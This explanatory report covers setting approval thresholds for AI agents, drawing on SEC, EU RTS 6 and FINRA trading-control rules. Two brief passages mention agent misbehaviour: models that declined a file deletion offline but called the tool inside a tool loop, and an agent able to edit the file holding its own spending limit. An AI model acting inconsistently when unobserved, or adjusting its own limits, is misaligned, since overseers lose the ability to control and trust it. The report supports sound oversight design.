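# How to set thresholds for which AI agent actions need human sign-off

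## What is an approval threshold, and why look to trading rules for one?

An approval threshold is a measured level above which an agent must stop and wait for a person's decision. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as paying, deleting or sending. If a firm lets its agent spend up to $5,000 without asking and sends anything larger to a manager, its approval threshold is $5,000. Both the number and what it measures are hard to choose. Financial markets have worked on a similar problem since trading programs began sending orders faster than anyone could read them. Their regulators and trade bodies have written down how to limit such programs, who may override a limit and how to shut a program down.

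### One payment and one stock order

Consider a purchasing agent at a mid-sized firm. It can search for products, email suppliers, edit the firm's records and pay invoices. A supplier sends a bill for $4,800, and an employee asks the agent to settle it. (All sums in this example are illustrative.)

The language model at the core of the agent can request a payment but cannot make one. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, explains that the model emits a structured request with a tool's name and arguments, and the developer's own code usually runs the operation and returns the result. Here the request names the payment tool, the supplier's account and the sum of $4,800. The firm's software reads those arguments and instructs the bank to pay. Once the bank has paid, the confirmation goes back to the model, which then requests another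 tool or finishes. Each call that reads or changes something outside the model is one action. A catalogue search is therefore an action, as a payment is, though few firms would want a manager to approve searches.

A check can sit at several points on this path. The earliest is the model itself, which can ask a person before it requests any action. In *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents ask before acting, the model can answer each turn with a tool call, a question, a refusal or an explanation. But a model's restraint may not be very dependable. In one file-deletion scenario, several models chose not to act when the test presented the choice offline, but called the tool, with different arguments, when they were working in a loop with tools.

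The firm's own software, which sits between the model's request and the bank, is a more reliable place for the check. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness. Some harnesses pause before every consequential action, while others halt the agent only on particular signals, such as an irreversible operation or low confidence. A check in the harness works even when the model misjudges the situation, because nothing reaches the bank until the software passes it on. However, the firm has to run the tool itself. Anthropic's servers run a few tools, including web search and code execution, and the developer usually sees those calls only after they have finished.

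Later in the process, the bank can apply its own limits. Zhou and colleagues also describe AP2, a Google payment protocol for agents built around authorisation, signatures and proof of each transaction, which could give a bank or merchant something to check. The last opportunity to intervene comes after the payment, when somebody reviews the record. This review is much more useful for a mistaken edit to a supplier's address than for money that has already left the account.

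A stock order takes a similar route. An order is an instruction to buy or sell, and its execution is the trade that results. *Trade Execution* (2013), an investor guide from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explains that an order placed through an online account goes to a broker, who decides which market to send it to, though many account holders assume they have a direct connection to the market. The SEC's *Broker-Dealer Registration* defines a broker as trading for the account of others and a dealer as trading for its own account. A "broker-dealer" is a firm that does either or both. The notional value of an order is the number of shares times the price, so 300 shares at $20 have a notional value of $6,000. A credit limit is the most that a broker-dealer will let a customer run up in orders and trades.

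A pre-trade control is an automatic check on an order before it reaches the market. According to *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), a guide from the trade association FIA, futures markets often apply the same control at more than one point. A trader caps the size of its own orders to stay within its risk tolerance. The broker caps them again, at a level set after reviewing the customer's risk, and the exchange caps them a third time so that an outsized order does not distort the price. The control is repeated deliberately because each party is protecting something different. The purchasing agent's firm and its bank are in a roughly similar position, since the bank may be willing to make a payment that the firm would regret.

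### What a check can do

A check can allow an action, escalate it, refuse it, or stop the whole program. For example, the purchasing agent's $4,800 payment goes through, while a $7,500 bill exceeds the $5,000 threshold and waits for the purchasing manager. The software refuses a payment to a supplier on the firm's blocked list, and it shuts the agent off when the agent requests forty payments within a minute.

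Escalation means holding an action until a person approves or refuses it. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which the software saves the complete request, sends it to an approver and pauses that task, while the agent can work on others. If the approver approves, the software resumes from the saved copy, so the amount cannot change between request and payment. If the approver refuses, the agent receives the reason.

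There are two kinds of refusal. A hard block is a limit that the person or program placing the order cannot override. A soft block is a warning that the person placing the order can override, so it only helps if that person is willing to stop and read it. A kill switch immediately stops the whole program or cancels its pending actions, rather than blocking a single request. European Union trading rules call this "kill functionality".

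Writers on agents mostly agree that a plain yes or no is not enough. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, lists six further interventions, including narrowing what an agent may do and rolling back what it has done. For setting thresholds, the order of the tests probably matters more than the number of outcomes. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that applies its "deny" rules first, then its "allow" rules, and sends whatever is left to a human. The number of requests the purchasing manager sees in a day therefore depends on how broadly the firm wrote its deny and allow rules, and nobody sets it directly.

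Exchanges handle a breach differently. The SEC's *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2020) let the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) offer its members optional risk controls. If a single order exceeds its limit, the exchange rejects it. If a member's daily total exceeds its limit, the firm that set the limit has chosen beforehand whether the exchange sends a notification and carries on, blocks new orders, or blocks new orders and cancels most of those still waiting. These responses are automatic, but the exchange uses a separate kill switch only when a firm expressly directs it to. None of these options holds an order while somebody considers it, so they lack the escalation that is the purpose of an approval threshold.

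### One action or the running total

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a compact example of a written escalation rule. The agent escalates if any one of three conditions holds:

*p* < *τ*, or the action is irreversible, or cost > *B*

Here *p* is the estimated probability that the action will succeed, *τ* is the lowest acceptable probability, and *B* is the amount the agent may spend on its own. With *B* at $5,000, the $4,800 invoice passes the spending test. But the guide counts purchases as irreversible actions, and meeting any one of its conditions sends an action to a human. Every purchase would therefore need sign-off, even a small one, and the spending limit would rarely affect the decision. A firm that wants the limit to matter has to take small payments off the irreversible list and accept that it will not get some of them back.

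The formula also leaves open whether "cost" means the cost of this payment or of everything the agent has spent today. A per-action limit applies to each action alone, while an aggregate limit applies to the running total. Under a per-action limit of $5,000, the purchasing agent could pay twelve invoices of $4,800, or $57,600 in total, without asking anyone. An additional aggregate limit of $20,000 a day would let the first four payments through, for a total of $19,200, and hold the fifth for approval.

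Splitting means dividing one large action into smaller ones that each stay under a limit, whether or not anyone intends to evade it. A supplier that bills for each delivery instead of monthly does this innocently. Tallam makes the broader point that a sequence of permitted steps can change a business process in a way that nobody authorised, and adds that the engines firms commonly use to enforce access rules evaluate each request independently. Enforcing a limit on the combined total requires software that keeps track of earlier actions.

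The per-action limit is still needed alongside the daily one. If the agent misreads a bill for $1,500 as $15,000, the payment fits inside the day's $20,000, and only the per-action limit catches it. The NYSE's published list of controls includes a cap on the dollar value of a single order and another on the total value of a firm's purchases and sales over the day. It also includes thresholds for the rate of orders and for duplicates, which can catch a program repeating itself even when the sums are small.

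An aggregate limit needs a definition of what counts toward the total. Exposure is the most that could be lost or owed on actions already taken or still pending. According to the SEC order, the NYSE's daily limit counts both waiting orders and those that have traded. It also treats buying and selling as positive amounts, so they don't cancel out. FIA likewise recommends that position limits include working orders, which the market has yet to fill. For the purchasing agent, a payment scheduled on Monday for Friday would have to count on Monday. Otherwise the agent could queue up a month's worth of payments before the first one counted toward the total.

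### Why trading needed limits at machine speed

Before 2011, some broker-dealers let customers send orders straight to American stock exchanges under the broker-dealer's identifier without checking them first, although the broker-dealer remained legally responsible for every trade. Traders called this "naked" access. When the SEC adopted its market access rule (SEC, 2010), it cited a press report that naked access accounted for 38 percent of average daily US stock volume. It also cited reports that Google's shares fell by as much as 93 percent on one day in 2008 after a single market participant sent a stream of erroneous orders.

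The SEC's main illustration was a piece of arithmetic. Automated programs could place more than 1,000 orders a second, a rate the agency took from a letter by a brokerage firm. Suppose that such a program malfunctions and repeats an order for 300 shares at $20, and that nobody notices for two minutes:

1,000 orders × 120 seconds = 120,000 orders

120,000 orders × 300 shares × $20 = $720 million

This case is hypothetical, but it explains much about the controls that followed. Each order is worth $6,000, so a per-order cap of $10,000 would let all 120,000 through. Only a limit on the total, the rate or the repetition would catch them. Human approval of each order would also have been impractical, since one person spending ten seconds on each would need about two weeks without sleep to review two minutes' worth. The SEC concluded that effective financial controls had to be automatic and had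 to act before an order reached the market. Its Rule 15c3-5 requires broker-dealers with market access to have such controls. Even so, in 2012 faulty software cost the brokerage Knight Capital hundreds of millions of dollars in under an hour.

The purchasing agent is much slower, because every tool call involves a round trip to the model, but it can still do damage faster than an office would notice. One mistaken payment of $4,800 every ten seconds comes to about $1.7 million in an hour. Unlike a trading desk that sends a thousand orders a second, a firm that pays thirty invoices a day has time for a person to check the doubtful ones. This makes escalation attractive, but a reviewer's attention is limited. The detection rate is the share of harmful actions that a reviewer refuses when asked. Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention as mostly harmless requests pile up. A lower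 threshold sends more harmful actions to the reviewer, but it may also make the reviewer less likely to notice them.

### What might carry over

Some borrowing from trading rules has already begun, mostly for AI agents that trade. FIA states that its practices apply to artificial intelligence as well as older technology. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) tested trading controls in simulated markets with 400 agents run by language models. Hard limits combined with a fast response path removed the crashes that the agents had caused and amplified, for all three models tested. This is encouraging, but it is close to the easiest case because the agents were sending orders. An order comes with a quantity, usually a price, and a market on which to check both.

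The purchasing agent's other actions, such as emailing a commitment to a delivery date or deleting a supplier record, have no notional value, though either might cost the firm more than the $4,800 invoice. The actor is also less familiar. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, from FINRA, the body that oversees American broker-dealers, observes that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees and may lack the predictability that ordinary supervision assumes. And the trading controls above mostly reject or cancel orders, while an approval threshold hands the decision to a person who may be tired, hurried or absent. So the question is which parts of the trading method carry over to agents that pay, write and delete, and which worked only because they limited orders.

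## How do securities rules set limits on automated orders?

The main American rule on automated orders is the SEC's Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, which firms had to follow from July 2011. It covers every broker-dealer that can send orders directly to an exchange or to an alternative trading system, a venue that matches buyers and sellers without being an exchange. The SEC estimated that there were about 1,375 such firms. The rule applies to a firm's own trades as well as its customers' trades. Some commenters thought this was too broad, since the worst danger came from naked access, in which customers' orders reach the market without passing through the broker's controls. The SEC replied that a program can malfunction, or a customer can exceed a credit limit, whenever a firm trades. It also expected that firms with prudent controls would have little to change.

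The rule requires each firm to have controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of its market access, but it sets no dollar limit. It specifies what the controls must do, who may operate them and how often the firm must review them. Some controls enforce other laws, for example by stopping orders in a security that the customer may not trade. The others address financial risk and mistaken orders, and most of these need a threshold.

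### The two financial tests

In the first test, the broker's software rejects any order that would take the running total above a credit or capital threshold. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that "credit" generally refers to a customer's trading and "capital" to the broker's own. The broker must set an aggregate threshold for each customer and one for itself. It must also set finer limits, by sector, by security or otherwise, "where appropriate". For example, a broker might set a customer's overall limit at $1 million but allow only $100,000 in the shares of any one small company.

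The second test is for errors, and requires the software to reject orders that appear to be duplicates and orders whose price or size falls outside set parameters, either individually or over a short period. The SEC gives the example of a trader who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but enters an order for 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders have a notional value of $4,000, so a cap on value would treat them the same, but a comparison with the quoted price would catch the mistake. The purchasing agent could make a similar error by sending the correct amount, $4,800, to the wrong supplier, which a $5,000 threshold would also miss.

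Duplicate orders are harder to define. A customer who buys 300 shares ten times in a minute may be working through a large purchase, or may have a broken program. One commenter asked the SEC to drop the requirement or to confirm that brokers could apply reasonable standards, and another worried about rejecting orders that were not really duplicates. The agency kept the requirement but told brokers to consider each customer's type, trading patterns and order history. In effect, brokers have to base their software's test for suspicious repetition on what is normal for each customer.

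Firms must run both tests before the order reaches the market. Some firms had considered letting an excessive order through and immediately sending a cancellation, a method called "chase and cancel". Others had considered scrambling the order so that the exchange could not process it. SEC staff rejected both methods, because the order might trade anyway and the malformed messages could cause operational problems for the exchange.

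### Where the dollar figure comes from

The SEC expects a broker to set each customer's threshold after due diligence on the customer's business, financial condition, trading patterns and "other matters". The broker must document the decision, monitor whether the threshold remains appropriate and adjust it promptly if not. SEC staff say the exact threshold is a matter of reasonable business judgment, but the broker should be prepared to show why it chose that threshold and how the threshold meaningfully limits its exposure.

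These factors can imply different thresholds. Suppose that a pension fund with billions in assets buys up to $5 million of shares on its busiest days, while a small trading firm with $500,000 of capital buys and sells $20 million a day. The broker can probably base the pension fund's threshold on its trading patterns. A threshold of $6 million would rarely interfere with the fund's business, and the fund could easily pay for an error of that size. For the trading firm, a threshold based on past volume would be above $20 million, but one erroneous order of that size could cost more than the firm has. The SEC gives no formula for weighing a customer's trading patterns against its ability to pay. Since the stated aim is to limit the broker's exposure, it seems reasonable to give more weight to ability to pay, even if the customer complains about rejected orders.

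The credit limit also applies to only some of a customer's trades. SEC staff considered whether a broker that sets a customer's limit at $5 million should count trades in other products, such as futures and swaps, toward it. They said the broker should consider all of the customer's activity when choosing the limit, but need only deduct orders in securities sent to an exchange or ATS. A customer with a $5 million limit could therefore owe its broker considerably more than $5 million. A firm would have the same gap if it limited its purchasing agent's bank payments but ignored what the agent orders on credit.

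The SEC also suggests optional "early warning" mechanisms that alert the broker as a customer approaches its threshold. These alerts resemble an approval threshold more closely than rejecting the order does, because someone can investigate before the customer reaches the limit.

### Counting orders before they trade

One commenter wanted brokers to measure exposure by completed trades, so the software would block new orders and cancel open ones only after those trades had exceeded the limit. The SEC refused because a fast program can build up a large exposure before the first trades are reported back. Brokers must count each order when it is entered, without waiting for it to trade.

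This method can greatly overstate the risk of some strategies, because a program that continually posts and withdraws offers may complete only a small percentage of its orders. The SEC therefore lets a broker discount open orders based on how likely they are to trade, as long as a reasonable risk model supports the discount. The broker should keep checking the model's accuracy and correct the calculation when necessary. The release gives no standard discount rate.

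The calculation can be written as:

exposure = *F* + *q* × *O*

Here *F* is the value of the orders that have traded, *O* is the value of the open orders, including the new one, and *q* is the share of open orders that the model expects to trade. Suppose that a customer has a limit of $1,000,000. Its completed trades come to $300,000 and its open orders to $600,000, and it now enters an order for $150,000. The broker's model puts *q* at 40 percent. (These figures are also illustrative.)

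| How the broker counts | Calculation | Exposure | New order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed trades only | $300,000 | $300,000 | Accepted |
| Every order in full | $300,000 + $750,000 | $1,050,000 | Rejected |
| Open orders at 40 percent | $300,000 + 0.4 × $750,000 | $600,000 | Accepted |

The first method does not comply with the rule, while the other two can. However, the discount also lets the customer keep adding open orders until they total $1,750,000, because 40 percent of that is the remaining $700,000. If all of them traded, the exposure would be $2,050,000, more than twice the limit.

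How likely this is depends on whether open orders tend to trade at the same time. They may well when prices move sharply, since a sudden fall can reach many waiting buy orders at once. A model that is accurate on average could then fail on the day the limit matters most. A cautious broker might use a rate from unusually bad days. At a rate of 70 percent, the new order would still go through, but the customer could have no more than $1,000,000 in open orders, and the worst case would be $1,300,000.

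The discount probably isn't much use for the purchasing agent's payments. Nearly every payment it schedules will go through, so *q* is close to 1. The discount might make more sense for purchase offers that suppliers often decline.

### One limit across five exchanges

An aggregate limit is easy to enforce when all of a customer's orders pass through one piece of software, but often they do not. A broker may use separate controls at each exchange, and those controls may be unable to share a running total.

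In an SEC example, a broker sets a customer's aggregate limit at $1,000,000 and gives the customer access to five exchanges or alternative trading systems (ATSs). The broker may comply by setting a $200,000 limit at each venue, but it may not raise the limit at one because the customer has left room at another. It must check orders at each venue as if the customer had already used up its limits at the other four.

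This keeps the customer within the total limit but blocks some orders unnecessarily. If the customer has no other orders that day and places one for $250,000 at a single exchange, the software will reject it, although it would use only a quarter of the $1,000,000 total. If the broker raised that exchange's limit to $400,000 and left the others at $200,000 each, the order would go through, but the customer could exceed the total by trading up to the limit at every exchange, for a combined $1,200,000. To share unused room safely, a broker needs software that checks orders to all the exchanges before they go out.

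Some firms have made the opposite mistake and given each account or user ID a limit that would suit the customer as a whole. FINRA's *Market Access Controls*, a set of examination findings from 2017, describes a firm that gave traders at an affiliated broker-dealer their own IDs. Some IDs had buying power of hundreds of millions of dollars each, and together the IDs had several billion. The firm could not produce any data to support these figures. FINRA notes that a firm can unintentionally multiply a customer's limit by giving the customer several accounts, trading platforms or user IDs. Each limit may look reasonable on its own, so somebody has to add them up to see the problem.

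### Who controls the limit

The financial controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", meaning that the broker's own staff can monitor them in real time and nobody else can adjust them. The SEC was responding to brokers that had relied on customers' assurances. The broker takes on the immediate financial risk of every order, and a customer that controlled its own limit would in effect be policing itself.

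The broker can buy the software from an outside company and even leave it on that company's premises. The company can change a setting as the broker's agent, but it needs a specific instruction from the broker for each change. It must also be independent of the customer. The SEC judges this by the substance of the relationship, so a company that shares no ownership with the customer may still not qualify if the two do a lot of business together. The broker has to investigate whether the software works and cannot rely on the supplier's assurance alone, even if the supplier is an exchange.

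Some commenters objected to this arrangement because they thought exchanges were better placed to run certain checks, since they could treat all incoming orders uniformly. Others argued that large customers had technology as good as any broker's, and that another layer of checks would slow their trading. The SEC agreed that exchange controls were useful and that some customers had effective systems, but it still made the broker responsible for the checks because the broker provides the access and is accountable for the trades. Customers may apply stricter limits, but the broker cannot rely on a customer's system to meet its own obligations.

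The one exception allows a broker to hand certain regulatory checks, such as surveillance for manipulation, to a customer that is also a registered broker-dealer and has better information about the person behind the trades. The two firms need a written contract, and the original broker remains ultimately responsible. SEC staff emphasise that the exception never extends to the financial limits.

A firm could easily break the same principle with a purchasing agent. If the agent can edit the settings file that holds its $5,000 threshold, it controls its own limit, regardless of the firm's written policy. The agent's supplier is in a less clear position, because it resembles the outside company that builds a broker's controls but also has an interest in the agent finishing its tasks with few interruptions. A firm following the SEC's approach would at least test the supplier's controls itself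 and keep the power to change the threshold.

After a limit blocks an order, the broker may raise it if the broker decides that a higher threshold is appropriate in the circumstances, follows its written procedures and records its reasons. At least once a year, the broker must also review its market access business and document whether the controls are effective. The chief executive, or an equivalent officer, must then certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place.

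Some commenters called the certification costly, and others wanted the chief risk officer, the chief compliance officer or an outside firm to make it. The SEC kept it with the chief executive because of the risks involved and the speed at which markets and firms change. The firm may combine it in one document with a similar certificate that FINRA requires. The chief executive certifies the system of controls and is unlikely to examine every customer's threshold, but having to sign gives senior management a reason to ask how the thresholds were set.

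### The European approach

The European Union's equivalent is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, which covers investment firms that trade by algorithm. It is more specific than the American rule about what a firm must measure. Article 15(1) requires four controls for all financial instruments:

- price collars, which block or cancel orders outside set price parameters
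- a maximum value for an order
- a maximum volume, meaning the number of shares or other units in an order
- a maximum number of messages that submit, change or cancel orders

An order can be small by value but large by volume. An order for 100,000 shares at five cents each is worth only €5,000, but it may be larger than everything else that trades in that share all day. The message limit covers a risk that neither value nor volume measures. A program that submits and cancels the same small order thousands of times can burden the exchange even if it never makes a trade and its exposure stays close to zero.

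Article 15(2) requires a firm to include every order in the calculation as soon as it sends the order to a trading venue. The European Commission thus agrees with the SEC that orders count when they are entered, though Article 15 does not expressly allow firms to discount orders that may not trade.

Under Article 15(4), a firm bases its market and credit risk limits on its capital, strategy, risk tolerance and arrangements for clearing, the process that settles trades. It must also consider its experience, including how long it has traded by algorithm, and its reliance on outside suppliers. These factors are about the firm, whereas the American list is mainly about the customer. They seem to imply that a firm new to algorithmic trading and using a supplier's software should start with lower limits than an experienced firm of the same size. It would be sensible to apply the same principle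 to a firm in its first month with a purchasing agent.

The firm must then adjust these limits as prices and liquidity change, because an unchanged limit can become too loose. Liquidity is the ease with which traders can buy or sell without moving the price. Suppose a firm caps orders for a stock at 50,000 shares, which is 5 percent of the million shares that normally trade each day. If trading falls to 200,000 shares a day, an order of 50,000 is 25 percent of daily trading and will probably move the price much more. To stay at 5 percent, the firm would have to lower its cap to 10,000.

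Article 15(5) requires a firm to block or cancel a trader's orders when it becomes aware that the trader does not have permission to trade the instrument. The firm must also block or cancel orders that could take it past its own risk thresholds. Where appropriate, it must apply controls to individual clients, instruments, traders, trading desks and the firm as a whole. Other provisions of RTS 6 cover repeated executions, overrides and kill functionality, and some of them require a person to act.

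These requirements have been fairly stable. The United Kingdom kept RTS 6 after leaving the EU, and the text on its official legislation site in February 2026 still contained all four controls. That same month, ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, gave national regulators new, non-binding guidance on applying the EU rules in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). In the United States, FINRA's 2026 guidance treats Rule 15c3-5 as fully in force. Law360's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Trade-Through Rule* reports a proposal to repeal a separate rule that stops exchanges from executing trades at prices worse than those displayed elsewhere. Rule 15c3-5 refers to that rule in an exception for brokers that route orders between venues, so repeal might require minor edits to Rule 15c3-5, but it would not affect how firms set their thresholds.

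Evidence on how well European firms apply the controls is mixed. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money and found adequate pre-trade controls at all of them. Most calibrated the controls to the type of algorithm and asset, but in some cases it was unclear who was responsible for a control, and some compliance staff poorly understood how the controls worked. A wider ESMA check in 2024, which followed a sudden market crash in the Nordic countries in 2022, found that most firms had pre-trade controls but that their practices often diverged and were "not always robust". The ESMA finding is probably a better guide to the ordinary firm, because the FCA's sample was small and made up of specialists.

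ESMA also says it would be good practice to retest a trading system after certain changes, including a change to a risk threshold. It warns that a series of small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. That warning is useful for any firm that plans to raise an agent's threshold a little at a time.

### What examiners found wrong with thresholds

FINRA publishes an annual report on problems that its examiners find at American brokers. *Market Access Rule*, a chapter of the 2026 report, describes firms that set thresholds unreasonable for their business or lacked documents to justify them. Some firms relied on several separate control systems and never considered a customer's combined activity. Others raised a limit for the day without prior approval or a recorded reason, or had no way to ensure that it returned to its old level. Some also let an exchange or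 alternative trading system (ATS) set the threshold for them, so they did not have direct and exclusive control over it.

The 2025 chapter, also titled *Market Access Rule*, has most of the same findings as the 2026 chapter, in almost the same words. FINRA criticised firms in 2025 for not establishing limits for trading on alternative trading systems, and in 2026 for not establishing *reasonable* limits for trading on those systems and exchanges. In 2026 it also extended the finding on unreasonable thresholds to explicitly cover capital, credit and duplicate orders. FINRA may have shifted its attention from whether firms have limits to whether those limits are reasonable, or it may simply have improved the drafting. It does not report how many firms had each problem, so we can't tell from the chapters whether thresholds are improving.

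The 2017 findings describe a firm whose control compared each order with the security's average daily volume. This is a sensible way to catch orders that are too large for the market, but the firm set the threshold at 500 percent. For a stock that trades a million shares a day, the control would have allowed an order for up to five million. It would have stopped hardly any orders, and FINRA called the threshold unreasonable.

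Other firms chose a plausible percentage but applied it to a poor reference price. A common check measures how far an order's price is from the best current quotes. It does not work for a market order, which has no price to compare because it is an instruction to trade at whatever price is available. The check can also fail before the market opens, when few traders have posted quotes. Suppose a share last sold for $20 and the only early offer to sell is at $30. A check that halts buy orders priced more than 10 percent above the best offer would allow anything up to $33. A mistaken order at $29 would pass, though it is 45 percent above the last sale. FINRA recommends switching to the last sale price when the gap between quotes is unusually wide.

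The examiners also found that some firms excluded whole types of order from their price controls. FINRA's examples for 2026 include certain orders that execute at the market close and orders whose price automatically follows the market. Firms can introduce such exclusions to reduce false alarms, but price controls are partly meant to check aggressively priced orders.

### Reasonable design or a fixed number?

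Many of these failures might seem to support a fixed numerical limit. A firm that must keep every order below a published limit knows whether it complies, and an examiner can check in minutes. Under a reasonableness standard, the firm may not learn that it fell short until an examiner disagrees.

In 2010, several commenters said the requirement for finer limits "where appropriate" was unclear and asked the SEC to explain or remove it. One called it vague and feared that a broker could break the rule by failing to divide its limits finely enough. Another saw no need for it when a broker already had an aggregate limit. The SEC replied that the wording was meant to give brokers flexibility, and that each should assess its own business and customers to decide whether finer limits made sense. This explains why the SEC did not specify the limits, but it is less helpful to a broker who wants to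 know in advance which limits would comply.

The commenters mostly supported the "reasonably designed" standard, however, even though it relies on judgment, and the SEC gave a good reason for it. A broker that serves only retail investors needs different controls from one that serves high-frequency traders. A national cap of, say, $10 million per customer would not protect the retail broker from a customer with $20,000 in the account, and it would stop much of the other broker's ordinary business. Raising the cap to suit the largest traders would make it useless for nearly everyone else.

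The flexible standard creates work for each firm, which has to set and defend its own limits. The SEC estimated that the initial technology work would take an average of 150 hours, or about $35,000 if a firm paid someone else to do it. Two commenters thought the agency's figures for outside suppliers were far too low and put the cost at more than $1 million and more than $2 million a year. The SEC answered that its average was low because most firms already came close to complying. Both sides could be right, since a firm that had relied on naked access would have to build or buy nearly everything.

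A ratio is an option between a fixed amount and open-ended judgment. RTS 6 contains some numbers, mostly for system performance. For example, real-time alerts must arrive within five seconds, and a firm's systems must be able to handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months. The second requirement uses the same multiplier for every firm, but the resulting volume depends on the firm's own record. A regulator could similarly cap order size at a percentage of average daily volume. A cap of 100 percent would have ruled out the 500 percent limit the firm chose, though it would occasionally block a legitimate order in a thinly traded share. Neither the SEC nor the European Commission adopted such a ratio for trading thresholds.

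The case for leaving a decision to the firm's judgment seems stronger for the level of a limit than for how the firm maintains it. The right level varies with the customer, but every firm should probably add up its limits, record the reasons for them and reverse temporary increases. Most of what FINRA found in 2025 and 2026 were problems with maintaining limits, which a firm could have avoided without knowing the ideal level. A firm choosing between $5,000 and $7,000 for its purchasing agent faces the same uncertainty about the level, but it can still write down which past invoices and possible losses it considered and set a date to review them.

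## When do trading rules require a human, and what does a kill switch do?

Trading systems normally reject an order that breaches a limit, without sending it to a person for approval. The trader can correct and resend the order or give up. RTS 6, the European Commission's regulation for firms that trade by algorithm, gives people a role at only a few defined points. They restart a program that has repeated itself too often, let a single blocked order through, monitor trading in real time, and cancel orders in an emergency.

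Rejecting a trading order makes more sense than holding it for approval, because orders go stale quickly. If a broker held an order to buy at $20 until a manager returned from lunch, the share might cost $21 and the order might no longer make sense. An invoice for $7,500 will still be for $7,500 tomorrow, so a firm loses much less by letting it wait. This is probably the main reason approval thresholds are more practical for a purchasing agent than for a trading program.

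Some trading firms require a trader to authorise orders, singly or in batches, before they go to a trading venue. ESMA notes that some of these firms may argue that the rules on algorithmic trading therefore don't apply to them. ESMA disagrees, because a program still determined the price, quantity or timing. A firm with human sign-off therefore needs the same automatic limits as a firm without it. That seems right for AI agents too, since a hurried manager could approve a payment of $48,000 that should have been $4,800.

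### Restarting a program that repeats itself

Article 15(3) of RTS 6 requires firms to control how many times a trading strategy runs. After a number of repeated executions that the firm sets in advance, the trading system automatically switches off until a designated staff member turns it back on.

The SEC's hypothetical faulty program sent 1,000 orders a second. If each order had counted as one repetition, a cap of 500 would have stopped the program after half a second, with $3 million of orders sent instead of $720 million. The staff member gets involved after the software has stopped the program, so if the response is slow, the firm loses some trading time but sends no more erroneous orders.

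The article does not list what the staff member must check before restarting the system, and it does not require that person to be independent of the trader. ESMA partly fills this gap by expecting firms to have written procedures for what happens after the control triggers.

American exchanges offer a similar control that needs no person. NYSE (2025) describes an optional limit on consecutive duplicate orders, counted over a period the firm can set between half a second and ten seconds. The exchange rejects further duplicates once the count reaches the limit and accepts them again when the count falls. This is convenient for a customer deliberately buying in small pieces, but a broken program that repeats itself slowly enough would never reach the limit. RTS 6 does not specify a counting period, so a European firm could count over the whole day and catch such a program.

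The equivalent for the purchasing agent would be to switch off the payment tool after, say, twenty payments, until an employee has reviewed them. One review then covers all twenty, and seeing them together may make a pattern easier to notice, such as four payments to an unfamiliar supplier. But the money has already gone by then. With a per-action limit of $5,000, the agent could pay out as much as $100,000 between reviews. The method is better suited to edits that the firm can reverse.

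### Letting one blocked order through

Article 15(6) is the closest thing in RTS 6 to an approval threshold. Suppose a pension fund is changing its investments and needs to sell far more shares than usual, but its broker's controls block the order. The broker may override the block only for that trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the order, and a designated individual must authorise it.

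ESMA adds that traders should not override a hard block, even with someone else's consent, without a thorough review of the parameters behind it. It also says they should not split the order to get under the limit. The two provisions don't quite match, because Article 15(6) covers a single trade and ESMA's review covers the limit itself. A cautious firm would check both the trade and the limit, since a legitimate order that hits a limit is some evidence that the limit is too low.

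A trader can override a soft block without anyone else's approval. ESMA recommends that overriding take some effort, such as re-entering the order's details, because people can dismiss warnings without reading them, as happened when a Citigroup trader made an error in 2022.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), usually called RTS 7, sets a similar procedure for EU trading venues. The venue rejects an order that breaches its limit, but can authorise a specific order or set of orders if the member firm asks. The pension fund's sale might therefore need one exemption from the broker and another from the exchange.

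Both procedures require someone who wants the trade to ask for it. An agent's escalated payment, by contrast, enters the manager's queue whether or not anyone cares about it. A firm could copy the trading procedure by refusing the $7,500 payment and leaving it to the employee who needs it to apply for an exemption. The manager would see fewer requests, each from someone who could explain it, but some legitimate bills would go unpaid until a supplier complained.

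However the request arrives, the approval should cover only one supplier, one invoice and one amount, and it should expire if the agent does not use it. If the firm is granting ten exemptions a day, they are no longer exceptional, and the firm should reconsider the threshold.

### Watching in real time

Article 16 requires a firm to monitor its algorithmic trading for signs of disorder while it is sending orders. The trader in charge of the algorithm must do this, and so must either the risk management function or an independent risk control function. The independent monitor can work for an outside company, but must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge the trader's decisions. ESMA says that the head of a trading desk is not independent of the desk's own traders. It also doubts that an IT department has the powers, tools and procedures to challenge a trader.

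The monitoring system must produce an alert within five seconds of the event, and the firm must have a process for acting on the alert "as soon as possible". In the SEC's example, the faulty program would send another 5,000 orders, worth $30 million, in those five seconds. Monitoring therefore can't replace automatic limits on a fast program. It is more useful for problems that no single limit measures, such as several algorithms that each stay within their limits but together push a price in one direction.

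Staff who receive an alert can respond more selectively than a limit can. According to ESMA, they may stop an algorithm from trading for a particular instrument, market or client, or stop it altogether. They may also cancel orders or withdraw from the market. ESMA also wants repeated soft blocks to trigger an alert, so that someone else notices when a trader keeps dismissing warnings. Regulators and trading venues must be able to reach the monitoring staff at all times, and the firm must periodically test its contact procedures, including the out-of-hours ones.

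The person monitoring the purchasing agent should likewise not be the employee who gave the agent its task. If the agent makes a mistaken payment of $4,800 every ten seconds, an alert sent within five seconds arrives before the next payment. But if the monitor takes ten minutes to respond, the agent can make 60 more payments, worth $288,000. A firm that runs its agent overnight needs either someone awake to answer alerts or a much lower automatic limit until morning.

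### What a kill switch can and cannot cancel

Article 12 requires a firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately in an emergency, at any or all of the trading venues it uses. This includes orders from its traders, desks and clients.

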